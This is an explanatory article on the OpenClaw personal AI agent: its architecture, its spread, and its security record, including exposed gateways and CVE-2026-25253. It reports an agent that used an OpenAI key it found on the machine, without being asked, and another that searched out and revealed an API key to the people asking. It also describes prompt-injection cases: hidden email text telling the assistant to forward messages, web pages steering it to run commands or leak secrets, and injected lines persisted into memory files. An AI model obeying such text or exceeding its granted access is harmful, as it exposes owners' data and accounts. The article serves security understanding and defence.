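# OpenClaw and Moltbook: the personal AI agent craze of early 2026 and its security record

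## How OpenClaw works and why its access is risky

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It carries out tasks using the owner's email account, browser, files and command line. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under another name, and by the end of January 2026 it had become a worldwide craze. On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where such agents post to one another.

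Both projects soon had a long record of security problems, most of which are hard to follow without knowing what the software does between receiving a message and answering it. OpenClaw's documentation describes the software as it was between April and September 2026, so an instance (one running copy) from January may have had different default settings.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program that calls it has to send all the text the answer should take into account, which is called the context.

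Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a control loop built around the model. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as tools for searching mail, opening a web page or running a command. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

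The program surrounding the model, not the model itself, accesses the mailbox, and it acts on whatever text the model returns. Anything that can influence that text can therefore affect what the program does. All the security problems discussed below stem from this.

OpenClaw is a program of this kind. Most people install it expecting a smarter chatbot but get a gateway process on their own machine, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The gateway is a server that runs all the time and connects the messaging apps, the model and the tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* documentation, a single gateway on each machine holds all the messaging connections, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Phones and other computers can connect to it as "nodes" and give the agent access to their camera, screen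 recording or location.

By default, the gateway listens only on the machine's internal address, which other computers cannot reach. Owners who want to connect from elsewhere are supposed to use a private network or an encrypted tunnel. An exposed instance is one whose gateway accepts connections from the open internet.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an owner on a bus sends the agent a WhatsApp message: "cancel my Thursday dentist appointment". WhatsApp's servers pass it to the gateway, which keeps a logged-in WhatsApp session open on the owner's computer at home. The owner can limit who may write to the agent, either with a list of allowed senders or by approving each new one. The gateway matches the message to a session (a stored conversation) and puts it in a queue. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains that the queue limits each session to one run at a time, so that two messages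 in quick succession do not start runs that interfere with each other.

Next, OpenClaw assembles the context, starting with the system prompt, a block of standing text that the owner does not see in the chat. Part of it comes from the project and covers how to use tools, follow a task through and behave safely. The rest comes from the owner's workspace, a folder of plain text files. SOUL.md sets the agent's personality and voice, AGENTS.md holds operating rules, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, such as the name of the owner's dentist.

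OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists these files among those loaded into the context on every turn, without the agent choosing to read them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes that SOUL.md is already there when the model starts its answer. Detailed daily notes are kept in a separate folder, which the agent searches when it needs them. The documentation gives a default limit of 60,000 characters for all the automatically loaded files combined. The limit for a single file was 12,000 characters in May 2026 and 20,000 by September, and the model sees a shortened copy of any file that exceeds it.

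A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches the agent a task such as searching a mailbox from the command line. To save space, the system prompt lists only each available skill's name, description and file location, and instructs the model to open the full instructions when a skill fits the task. Owners can write skills themselves or install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. The project's advice, which TechRadar repeats in *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, is to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

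The gateway now sends all of this, with the earlier conversation and the new message, to the model. In the dentist case, the model's first output might be a call to read the email skill. OpenClaw reads the file, adds its text to the context and calls the model again. The second output is a command that searches the mailbox for "dentist" and returns a confirmation email with the appointment time and a cancellation link. The full text of that email is now in the context too. The third output is a command to open the link in the browser and press the button, and the fourth is a message to the owner that the Thursday appointment is cancelled. OpenClaw sends that message through WhatsApp and saves the exchange, including the tool results, in a transcript on the owner's disk.

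By this point, a five-word request has led to four model calls, and the owner has seen one reply. OpenClaw can ask for approval before it runs a shell command, and the owner can restrict which tools the agent may use. But the owner sets these controls and can switch them off. By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours.

The safety section of the system prompt is weaker than any of them. It reminds the model not to seek power or evade oversight, but the OpenClaw documentation says, "Safety guardrails in the system prompt are advisory." They influence what the model is likely to produce but don't block anything.

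### The heartbeat and scheduled jobs

Much of OpenClaw's appeal was that it could act without a message from its owner. The blog The Agent Stack explains in *OpenClaw Architecture* that OpenClaw feels proactive because it processes other inputs, such as a timer, through the same loop as the owner's messages.

The timer is called the heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives its default interval as 30 minutes, or one hour for owners who connect to Anthropic's models by signing in with an account or token. At each heartbeat, the gateway sends the model a fixed message in the owner's place, telling it to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if there is one, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a set code if nothing needs attention. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist that the owner writes or asks the agent to write. A typical line tells the agent to quickly scan the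 inbox for anything urgent. OpenClaw discards replies that contain only the code, or the code with no more than 300 characters around it.

By default, OpenClaw does not send the result of a heartbeat to the owner's chat; the owner has to choose a destination for it. Each heartbeat is still a full agent turn, so an agent can work through an inbox at three in the morning and leave no message about it. Owners can confine heartbeats to certain hours, but by default they run day and night, which makes 48 turns a day at the 30-minute setting. If HEARTBEAT.md exists but is empty, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat to save money. If the file is missing, the heartbeat runs anyway, and what happens depends on the model's output.

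Heartbeats are also expensive. Each one normally sends the model the whole conversation history. The OpenClaw documentation estimates that this uses around 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if the owner has each heartbeat start in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, the total is nearly five million tokens with the full history and at most a quarter of a million with fresh sessions.

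OpenClaw has a scheduler, called cron after the Unix scheduler, for tasks that need an exact time. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, it runs in the gateway, not in the model. The gateway stores the jobs, keeps them through a restart and starts them when they are due, as long as it is running. A job can run once, at a fixed interval, on a calendar pattern or when another command finishes. It can start an agent turn, add a reminder to the main conversation, or run a shell command without using a model. Only someone with administrator rights over the gateway can set up a shell-command job, and the approval rules for the agent's own commands do not apply to it. The agent can also create reminders from inside a chat.

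OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* recommends cron for a report due at exactly nine and the heartbeat for checking an inbox every half hour. It also notes that every scheduled job leaves an entry in a ledger of background tasks, which the owner can list and audit, but heartbeats do not. OpenClaw's control panel hides heartbeat prompts and routine acknowledgments from the chat history, although the transcript can still contain them. An owner reviewing what the agent did overnight may therefore need to check the transcript as well as the ledger and chat history.

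Owners can go further by writing "standing orders" into the workspace files. According to the guide, these give the agent "permanent operating authority for defined programs". OpenClaw includes them in every session.

### What stays on the owner's machine

OpenClaw runs locally, as people often say, but not all of its data stays on the owner's machine, according to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*. The gateway, settings, transcripts and memory files are on that machine, but the model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Each call to a hosted model sends the provider the assembled context.

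| Data | On the owner's machine | Who else receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Yes, in transcripts | The chat platform and the model provider |
| SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and similar files | Yes | The model provider, on every turn |
| Emails, web pages and files the agent opens | Yes, as tool results in transcripts | The model provider |
| Passwords and access tokens | Yes, in OpenClaw's own folder | The services they unlock |
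| OpenClaw version, operating system, processor type | Yes | The OpenClaw Foundation, in a daily update check |

The dentist request would have sent the provider the owner's memory file, the recent conversation, the text of the confirmation email and anything else the mailbox search turned up. With the heartbeat on, much of the same material is sent again at every beat, even if the owner has written nothing. An owner can avoid sending it to a provider by running a model on the same machine, although the chat platform still carries the messages. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the project, receives very little. The project says the daily check contains no prompts, messages or keys.

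The agent starts in its workspace, but it can open any file on the computer that the gateway's user account can open, unless the owner has turned on a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can read or change). On a family laptop, those files may include tax returns, photographs and the folder with the passwords and tokens in the table above.

### Prompt injection

A conventional program with this much access would do what its programmers wrote, bugs aside, but OpenClaw's actions depend on the text it reads, and much of that text comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. In the dentist example, the confirmation email might contain white text on a white background asking any assistant that reads it to forward the ten most recent messages to some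 address. The owner wouldn't see this text, but the model would receive it with the rest of the email.

Letting only the owner message the agent gives little protection, because the content it reads can also carry hostile instructions. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* lists web pages, search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs as possible sources. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in which an owner asks the agent to research a topic on the web and write social media posts about it. One of the pages has instructions hidden in its code. Depending on the attacker's goal, the agent runs harmful commands, or reads secrets from the machine and publishes them in the posts.

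A competent person would recognise the line in the email as something the dentist's office had no business asking. A model can miss this because its input is one long sequence of tokens, in which the project's rules, SOUL.md, the owner's request and the stranger's email follow one another. Markers show where each part begins and whose it is, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give more weight to instructions in some positions than in others, but this is a strong tendency, and no mechanism behind it can enforce a rule.

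Database software once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Engineers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models. Developers train these models to follow instructions written in ordinary prose, which is also how emails are written.

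OpenClaw tries to make the boundary clearer. It wraps outside content in labels that mark it as untrusted and name its source, though these labels are just more text for the model to take into account. It also strips out the special markers that some self-hosted models treat as the start of a new speaker's turn, because a web page containing them could otherwise pass off its own text as a system message. The project claims only that this filter closes one particular loophole.

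Better models are more resistant to attacks. The OpenClaw documentation reports, second-hand, the results of a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project concludes that the choice of model is a real protection, and these figures support that. However, the figures are less reassuring than they look, for two reasons.

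An attack counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. But an agent that hides nothing can do the same damage if the heartbeat runs while the owner is asleep.

The attacker can also easily try again by sending another email. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some models will refuse the same trick every time, but an attacker who studies the refusals can change the trick. The same page cites published success rates above 80% against the best defences once human attackers adapt to them.

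An injection can also outlast the conversation it arrives in. As Bau Lab points out, OpenClaw's scaffold is plain text that the agent can read, edit and extend. The project also encourages owners to have the agent write lasting preferences into its own files. If a hostile web page gets the agent to add a line to MEMORY.md, OpenClaw will load that line on every later turn, among the owner's own instructions and without the label that marked it as coming from outside. The agent would read a line added to HEARTBEAT.md again at its next heartbeat.

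### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the British programmer who named prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that let attackers use it to steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. If an agent meets all three, a single paragraph planted in the untrusted content can make it send the private data to an attacker.

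This kind of theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing. An agent that reads the owner's files and can send messages, but never sees a stranger's words, gives the attacker no way to influence it. An agent that browses the web and posts online from an empty machine has nothing worth stealing. An agent that reads both private files and hostile web pages may well obey a hostile page, but it cannot leak the data if it has no way to send it.

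A typical OpenClaw set-up meets each of the conditions in several ways. The private data includes the inbox, the memory files and, without a sandbox, most of the disk. Untrusted content arrives with every email, search result and web page. An installed skill can also bring it in, which is a particular problem because the agent reads skills in order to follow them. The agent can send data out by email, on any connected messaging channel, by posting in a browser or by running a command that uploads a file. It can also leak data by fetching a web page, since the address it requests can contain the stolen text. Email alone is enough to meet all the conditions, because the inbox is private, anyone can put text into it, and an agent that can answer mail can also send it.

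The trifecta is a test for the risk of data theft, but an agent with a command line can do other harm without meeting all three conditions. An injected instruction can make it delete a folder or change a setting even if it has no way to send data out. Remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run commands on someone else's machine, normally requires a flaw in a program. If an agent reads strangers' text and has a shell, an attacker may only need to persuade it to run the commands.

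The defences that the OpenClaw documentation recommends mostly remove one of the conditions, and each has a drawback for the owner. The documentation advises keeping web search and browsing off for agents with powerful tools unless the owner needs them, but many owners installed OpenClaw for that combination. It also suggests keeping secrets out of the agent's reach and running sensitive tools in a sandbox, which the owner has to switch on.

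Its most interesting proposal is to have a second agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, read the untrusted mail and give a summary to the main agent, which never sees the original. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a hostile instruction can survive into the summary. The arrangement also depends on a setting that an owner could easily overlook. By default, OpenClaw lets every agent on a gateway message every other agent, so a malicious email can manipulate the reading agent into passing instructions to the others unless the owner restricts which agents may message each other.

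## November 2025 to January 2026: from a WhatsApp relay to a worldwide craze

Before OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a toolkit developers use to display PDFs in their apps. He then sold it and stayed away from programming for three years. Fortune (2026) reports that he built OpenClaw to help him "manage his digital life". He gives the fullest account of how he built it in a February 2026 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for OpenClaw*).

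He had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025. That spring he loaded his WhatsApp messages into a model and asked it questions such as what made a friendship meaningful, but he dropped the idea because he assumed the big AI companies would build such an assistant. In November, annoyed that it still didn't exist, he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that each incoming message started the agent on his computer and its answer went back to the chat. The prototype took an hour, and support for images took a few hours more.

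Soon afterwards Steinberger took it on a trip to Marrakesh, where he used it to translate and to find places, since WhatsApp worked even on a poor connection. One day he sent it a voice message without thinking. He had written no code for audio, but it replied. The agent had received a file with no extension, identified the format from the first bytes and converted it. It had no transcription software installed, so it used an OpenAI key it found on the machine to send the recording to OpenAI. Steinberger describes this as the moment the project clicked for him. It was also an early case of an agent using a credential in a way its owner had not asked for, and he learned of it only afterwards.

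The project spread once strangers could watch it work. A contributor known as Shadow sent in code that connected the agent to Discord, a chat service for online communities. Steinberger hesitated, because the program was meant to be a WhatsApp relay, then accepted the code and put his own agent in a public Discord server. He had not built a sandbox yet, so the only protection was an instruction telling the agent to listen only to him. Visitors tried to hack the agent while he kept working. On 1 January 2026 he gained his first fan with a large online following, who made videos about the project.

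Steinberger wrote most of the software through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running four to ten agents at once. By Fridman's count, he saved at least 6,600 sets of code changes in January. He says he reviews code that touches a database and skips the parts he finds boring.

### Five names in ten weeks

Steinberger released the software under another name before he called it Clawdbot. News reports often begin the story with Clawdbot, as AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026) does, and some state that this was the name at first release. Willison (2026) ran a script over every saved version of the project's README, the file that introduces the software on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that the headings changed as follows.

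| Date in the README | Name | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | Short for "WhatsApp relay" |
| 3 December 2025 | Clawdis | "Claw" joined to the TARDIS, the time machine in *Doctor Who* |
| 4 January 2026 | Clawdbot | A pun on Anthropic's Claude |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | Lobsters moult in order to grow |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | Open source, plus the claw |

Some chronologies date the name Clawdbot to 2 January, two days before the README changed. On either date, the software had already been public for more than five weeks under two other names. It was then called Clawdbot for less than four weeks.

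The mistake is easy to make because Steinberger's own assistant was called Clawd almost from the start. The project's late-January documentation, published under the name Moltbot, dates Clawd from 25 November to 27 January. Steinberger's announcement of the final name also begins with Clawd. But the program that the assistant ran in was called Warelay, then Clawdis, then Clawdbot.

### The hijacked accounts and the scam token

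Anthropic objected to the name once the project had become popular. By Steinberger's account, an employee sent a friendly email asking him to change it quickly. He asked for two days and didn't sleep through either night while he looked for a name with web domains and accounts still available. He then received a second email saying that Anthropic's lawyers were getting uneasy. This is probably the email that the project's log dates to 5 a.m. on 27 January. By 6:14 he had settled on Moltbot, a name from a brainstorm on Discord.

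Changing the name meant releasing the old account names, and people promoting cryptocurrency were waiting to take them. On X, Steinberger renamed the existing account in one browser window and tried to move an empty account to the old name in another, but someone else took the name in the roughly five seconds between the two clicks. According to the Moltbot log, the new holder of @clawdbot immediately posted a cryptocurrency wallet address. On GitHub, he renamed his personal account by mistake, and someone took its old name before he could correct the error. He also lost the main package name on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install software.

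According to Steinberger, the thieves used the stolen X account to promote new tokens, and used both it and his old GitHub name to distribute malware. Anyone who followed an older link or tutorial could have landed on an impostor's page. He doesn't say how many people downloaded anything. Contacts at the two companies helped him recover the GitHub name in a few hours and the X name in about a day. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger*, written while the thieves still controlled the X account, supports the main points.

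Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, reports that the scam token, $CLAWD, reached a total market value of 16 million US dollars before Steinberger publicly called it a scam and promised he would "never do a coin". Protos found that its price had fallen 96% in 24 hours. Binns writes that scammers launched the token during the name change, but Protos says somebody had launched it earlier. Binns also writes that the scammers made millions, but the peak value cannot establish this. Market value is the latest price multiplied by every token in existence, and the creators of a thinly traded token can rarely sell at that price.

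Steinberger told Fridman that he nearly deleted the project but kept it because other people had put time into it. He disliked the name Moltbot, so three days later he changed it again, this time in secret. He called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to check that "OpenClaw" would cause no trouble, planted decoy names, and paid 10,000 dollars for a business account on X to claim the handle. This rename mostly worked, though somebody copied the website to distribute malware and, according to OpenClaw's own log, another scam token appeared within minutes. Steinberger also says he had to give up the old domains to Anthropic and could not redirect their visitors to the new site.

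### What early users did with it

Federico Viticci, editor of MacStories, a site about Apple products, is one of the best-documented early users. In *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026), he describes running OpenClaw on a new Mac mini, separate from his main computer. He talked to it through Telegram and connected it to his Gmail, calendar, notes, lights and speakers. Each morning it sent him a report in text and audio.

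Viticci also had the agent replace an automation he had set up on Zapier, a paid service that links web applications. After each issue of his newsletter, Zapier had created a project for the next issue in his to-do list. After five minutes of discussion, the agent had written a scheduled job to do the same, which checked the newsletter's feed every few hours.

He used 180 million tokens on Anthropic's models this way in about a week. He doesn't give the dollar cost, and it can't be calculated from the token count alone because providers charge different rates for input, output and text they have recently processed. At the rate the OpenClaw documentation estimates, heartbeats that send the full conversation history would account for less than a fifth of those tokens.

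Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, read Viticci's article and installed the program on his MacBook Pro. In *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, he reports that he connected an email account, his calendar and several note-taking and to-do apps within about ten minutes, and that the set-up was the best part. He spent the week working on a personalised morning briefing, much like Viticci's, but it broke in ways that persuaded him to uninstall the software.

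Deni Béchard had no pressing use for an assistant when he tried one for *OpenClaw*, an article in Scientific American. He forwarded voice memos, and the agent installed transcription software and saved the transcripts to his desktop. He told it to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and it called from a Florida number as he was finishing the article. The most repeated story was about AJ Stuyvenberg, whose agent negotiated the price of a car. According to a second-hand account by Mason, a technology blogger, the agent researched fair prices on Reddit, contacted eight to ten dealerships and used each one's quote to bargain with the others.

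These accounts come from people who write about technology, and Stuyvenberg's became famous because it went well. They show what the software could do for attentive owners, but not how often it worked.

Many owners chose a Mac mini because the gateway has to run all the time and a separate machine keeps the agent away from personal files. The separation protects them less once they connect their own email account and calendar. Newton writes that Best Buy had sold out of Mac minis in San Francisco by the end of the weekend he installed the program. Other owners used a laptop they already had or rented a server.

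The software was free, but using a hosted model cost money. An analyst at the research firm Forrester cut his running costs by a factor of about 20 and concluded in *OpenClaw Is Dead* that a light personal assistant needs neither Opus nor Sonnet, Anthropic's more expensive models. Switching to a cheaper model weakens a protection against prompt injection, and Steinberger warns owners not to use cheap or weak local models. Owners whose agents wake every half hour have a constant financial incentive to ignore that advice.

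### What the GitHub figures measure

In its announcement of 30 January, OpenClaw claimed more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and two million visitors in a single week. Willison counted over 114,000 stars at the end of January and 196,000 on 15 February. By 2 March the project's GitHub page showed 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks. Growth had slowed from more than 5,000 stars a day in the first half of February to about 3,400 a day over the following two weeks.

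GitHub star and fork counts don't measure how many instances of a program exist or how many people own one. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add with a click, without installing or even reading the software. People who lose interest seldom remove their stars, many users never star a project at all, and sellers offer fake stars. A fork is a copy of the code under another person's account. Developers make forks to propose changes, but many never alter theirs.

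A better sign of involvement is that 600 people had contributed code by 15 February, in 10,000 sets of changes. Steinberger says many of them had never written software before and had their agents write the contribution, so he calls these "prompt requests". He was pleased that newcomers were learning how open-source projects work, and he and a few helpers had to review what they sent.

### Why it spread when Auto-GPT had faded

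Auto-GPT, OpenClaw's best-known predecessor, also passed 100,000 stars within weeks of its release in March 2023. The open-source program ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop to reach a goal that the user typed in. But it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal, and the excitement faded within months.

The comparison with Auto-GPT weakens two of the usual explanations for OpenClaw's success, its free licence and social media. Auto-GPT was also free and open source, and social media had made it famous too, so neither can account for the difference. The licence did help OpenClaw, since anyone could install, inspect and extend it without asking, and social media helps to explain the timing. Viticci's article reached more readers when the blogger Gruber (2026) quoted it on 26 January, and YouTube creators were promising a round-the-clock employee. Two renames and the opening of Moltbook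 followed within the same week.

Better models are a stronger explanation. Handling the voice message in Marrakesh took about six steps, and a failure at any of them would have ended the attempt. As an illustration, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a six-step task about 26% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it about 89% of the time. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore turn an amusing demonstration into something a person uses daily. Steinberger's explanation is that models trained to program well have learned to solve problems in general.

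Better models were necessary for the craze but not enough to cause it. Claude Code and Codex ran on the same models and had not caused a craze outside the software industry. Steinberger says OpenClaw is in many ways little different from those programs with their permission checks switched off.

The chat interface accounts for much of the rest. Viticci liked not having to install another app, and said that messaging the agent in Telegram felt like asking an actual assistant. Newton liked that he could easily reach it from his phone. Companies had put chatbots into messaging apps for years without this response, however. The chat window mattered because it connected to an agent with memory files, a heartbeat and access to the owner's accounts. Binns argues that the novelty was combining planning, tools and execution in one system, not the automation itself.

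That breadth of access is probably also why an individual released such an agent before the large companies did. A company with customers and legal liability has good reason not to release a product that can read every file and run any command. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Scientific American, says the value of such agents "requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". Willison, who had warned about rogue assistants since April 2023 and had not dared to install the agent himself, admitted that people were gaining real value by "throwing caution to the wind".

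For a long time, users had to download the program's source code and build it themselves, which kept out most people who weren't programmers. By late January, Newton could install it with a single command. People began to arrive on Discord asking what a terminal was. Steinberger told them that "if you're asking me those questions, you shouldn't use it", and he says they installed it anyway. IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reported a blunter warning on Discord from Shadow, by then one of the project's maintainers, that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous of a project" for anyone who "can't understand how to run a command line" to use safely.

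## Late January to February 2026: exposed gateways and remote takeover

Between late January and late February 2026, security researchers reported flaws in OpenClaw's gateway that could cause owners to lose control of their agents even if they had never installed a skill.

### Internet visitors who looked local

Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln searched the internet for OpenClaw control panels, the web pages where owners chat with their agents and change the gateway's settings, and found hundreds that anyone could load. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, dates the finding to 25 January, two days before the software, then called Clawdbot, was renamed. The blog HackingPassion gives a higher figure of more than 1,800 found within seconds using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

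A panel that loads may still require a login. According to the Russian magazine Xakep, O'Reilly checked several dozen instances by hand and found eight completely open. HackingPassion reports that 47 had a working login and the rest fell somewhere in between. Eight out of at least 55 is under 15%, but the sample wasn't random, so this is a poor estimate of the share of open gateways in general.

A stranger could use an open panel to read the owner's past conversations, copy the keys and access tokens for connected services, and run commands. O'Reilly singled out one owner who had connected an account on the encrypted messenger Signal to a publicly reachable gateway. The gateway exposed the codes for linking a new device to the account. Anyone who opened one on a phone with Signal installed could have gained full access to the account. Signal's encryption would not have protected the messages,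 because linked devices are meant to read them.

Getting more information out of an open instance took little skill. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes a test that the security company Bitsight ran on its own instance. The researchers asked the agent for its configuration file, which did not contain their Anthropic key. When they asked again, the agent ran a series of commands, searched the likely places and gave them the key.

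The cause was that the gateway accepted connections from its own machine without a password, a design that assumed only the owner could make them. But many people who run software on a server put a reverse proxy in front of it, a separate program such as nginx or Caddy that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. When a stranger's request reached the proxy, the proxy opened its own connection to the gateway. Both programs ran on the same machine, so the gateway treated the connection as local and let the stranger in.

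A proxy normally labels each request with the address it came from, so the gateway could have distinguished remote requests from local ones. OpenClaw lets the owner list trusted proxies. With the check in place, a connection that carries such a label from an unlisted proxy no longer counts as local, and the gateway rejects it if the owner has turned off the password.

O'Reilly told the technology site 404 Media that flaws like these "have been plaguing traditional software for decades". According to its article *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he also said that Steinberger began sending out fixes at once, and O'Reilly contributed some himself. Version 2026.1.29, the first under the name OpenClaw, removed the option to run a gateway with no login. BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects the agent to iMessage, had the same mistake. According to *CVE-2026-29613*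 in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, a stranger connecting through a proxy could skip the plugin's password and insert fake incoming messages. Version 2026.2.12 fixed the flaw.

Attackers looked for these gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and tried to bypass the gateway's login and run commands directly. The evidence for successful break-ins is thinner. Marr, writing for Intruder, which sells security scanning, reported compromised instances at several cloud providers in *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes attackers using OpenClaw to copy web content in bulk, but they could do that without taking over anyone else's instance.

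### How many gateways were exposed

*OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the internet-mapping company Censys, confirms that the project's documentation describes a local-only default, so owners had to change something to expose a gateway. Cruz reconstructs how they came to make that change. Xakep instead blames the exposure on a default setting that opened the gateway to every network.

An owner rents a cheap server and finds that the panel won't open from a laptop, because the gateway accepts connections only from the server itself. The set-up offers a "LAN" option, which sounds limited to a home network but makes the gateway listen on every network connection the server has, including the public one. The panel then shows an error because the page is unencrypted, and the owner turns on a setting, named in the error message, that allows the connection anyway. The gateway still requires a password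 or token, but the owner can choose one as short as a single letter. Other owners got round the same error with a reverse proxy, which could remove the login altogether.

From 27 January to 8 February, Bitsight scanned the whole internet daily for gateways on port 18789, OpenClaw's default. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that the scans found 679 instances on the first day and 31,674 on the last, about 47 times as many. On average, the count doubled every 2.2 days.

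TechTarget presents the two figures as a climb, but Cruz's account shows that the larger one is a running total of every distinct instance seen during the period, including those that people had tried for an afternoon and shut down. The increase therefore doesn't show how fast OpenClaw gained users, and the number of instances online on 8 February was almost certainly lower than that total.

The scan also missed everyone who kept the default settings. Its total could rise because more people installed OpenClaw or because a larger share of them put it on a rented server, as many influencers were recommending. The scan also began at the peak of the publicity. Google searches for "clawdbot" were highest on 27 January, and the number of instances Bitsight detected rose 177% by the next day. If the doubling had continued, the number of exposed gateways would have reached about 19 million by the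 end of February.

Other scanners counted different things. Censys searched for control panels by page title and found 21,639 on 31 January, but it searched only for the two previous names, so it would have missed any instance already updated to the version called OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses. Xakep reports that the company's count later passed 220,000 and then 780,000. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live instances on 31 March, and that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February.

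| Scanner | When | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 27 January | 679 | Instances on the default port |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Panels titled with either earlier name |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | 31,674 | Distinct instances, running total |
| SecurityScorecard | First published count | 40,214 | Exposed instances, some sharing an address |
| SecurityScorecard | Later count | Over 780,000 | Instances reachable from the internet |
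| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that answered a probe that day |

SecurityScorecard's highest count is more than 12 times the Censys figure for March. The dates differ, but the more likely reason is that SecurityScorecard defines an instance more loosely or keeps counting ones that have gone offline. The security company Penligent advises readers not to argue about whether the number is 40,000 or 220,000. That is reasonable for a business checking its own network, but the difference matters for estimating how many people were at risk. Cruz points out that one widely shared map of OpenClaw instances actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

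The figures in the table don't show how many gateways lacked a password. The control panel loads in a browser before the visitor logs in, so a scanner that recognises the page has shown only that the gateway is reachable. Some warnings nevertheless described reachable gateways as having no login. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* described more than 900 instances as "unauthenticated", although O'Reilly had found working logins on most of the instances whose status is known.

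A reachable gateway with a password can still be easy to break into if it runs an old version. SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the instances it observed vulnerable. It also linked 549 of them, or 1.4%, to earlier breach activity, which Infosecurity Magazine treats as a sign that takeovers were already happening. This is weak evidence because many of these gateways ran on rented servers, whose addresses pass from one customer to the next. A breach recorded at an address may therefore be older than the OpenClaw instance there.

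### A link that gave away the owner's token

The most serious flaw of these weeks, CVE-2026-25253, also affected owners who had never exposed their gateways. Its severity was rated 8.8 out of 10. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how a researcher at the company built an attack from two bugs, the first found by the company's code-scanning software and the second by him.

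The first bug was in the control panel, which runs in the owner's browser and connects to the gateway. The panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, saved that address, and connected immediately without asking. When it connected, it sent the owner's token, the long random string that the gateway accepts as proof of identity. An attacker could therefore steal the token by getting the owner to click a link that opened the owner's own panel with the attacker's server as the gateway address.

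A stolen token should be useless against a gateway that accepts only local connections, because the attacker cannot connect to it. The second bug removed that protection. Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from reading another site's data, a rule known as the same-origin policy, but they do not apply it to WebSockets, the two-way connections that the gateway uses. Instead, the browser tells the server which site is opening the connection and leaves the server to refuse it if necessary, and OpenClaw's gateway did not check which site was connecting.

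The attacker's page could run a script in the owner's browser that opened a connection to the gateway on the same computer. Binding a gateway to the local machine blocks connections from other machines, but not from the owner's browser, which is on that machine and runs code from untrusted websites.

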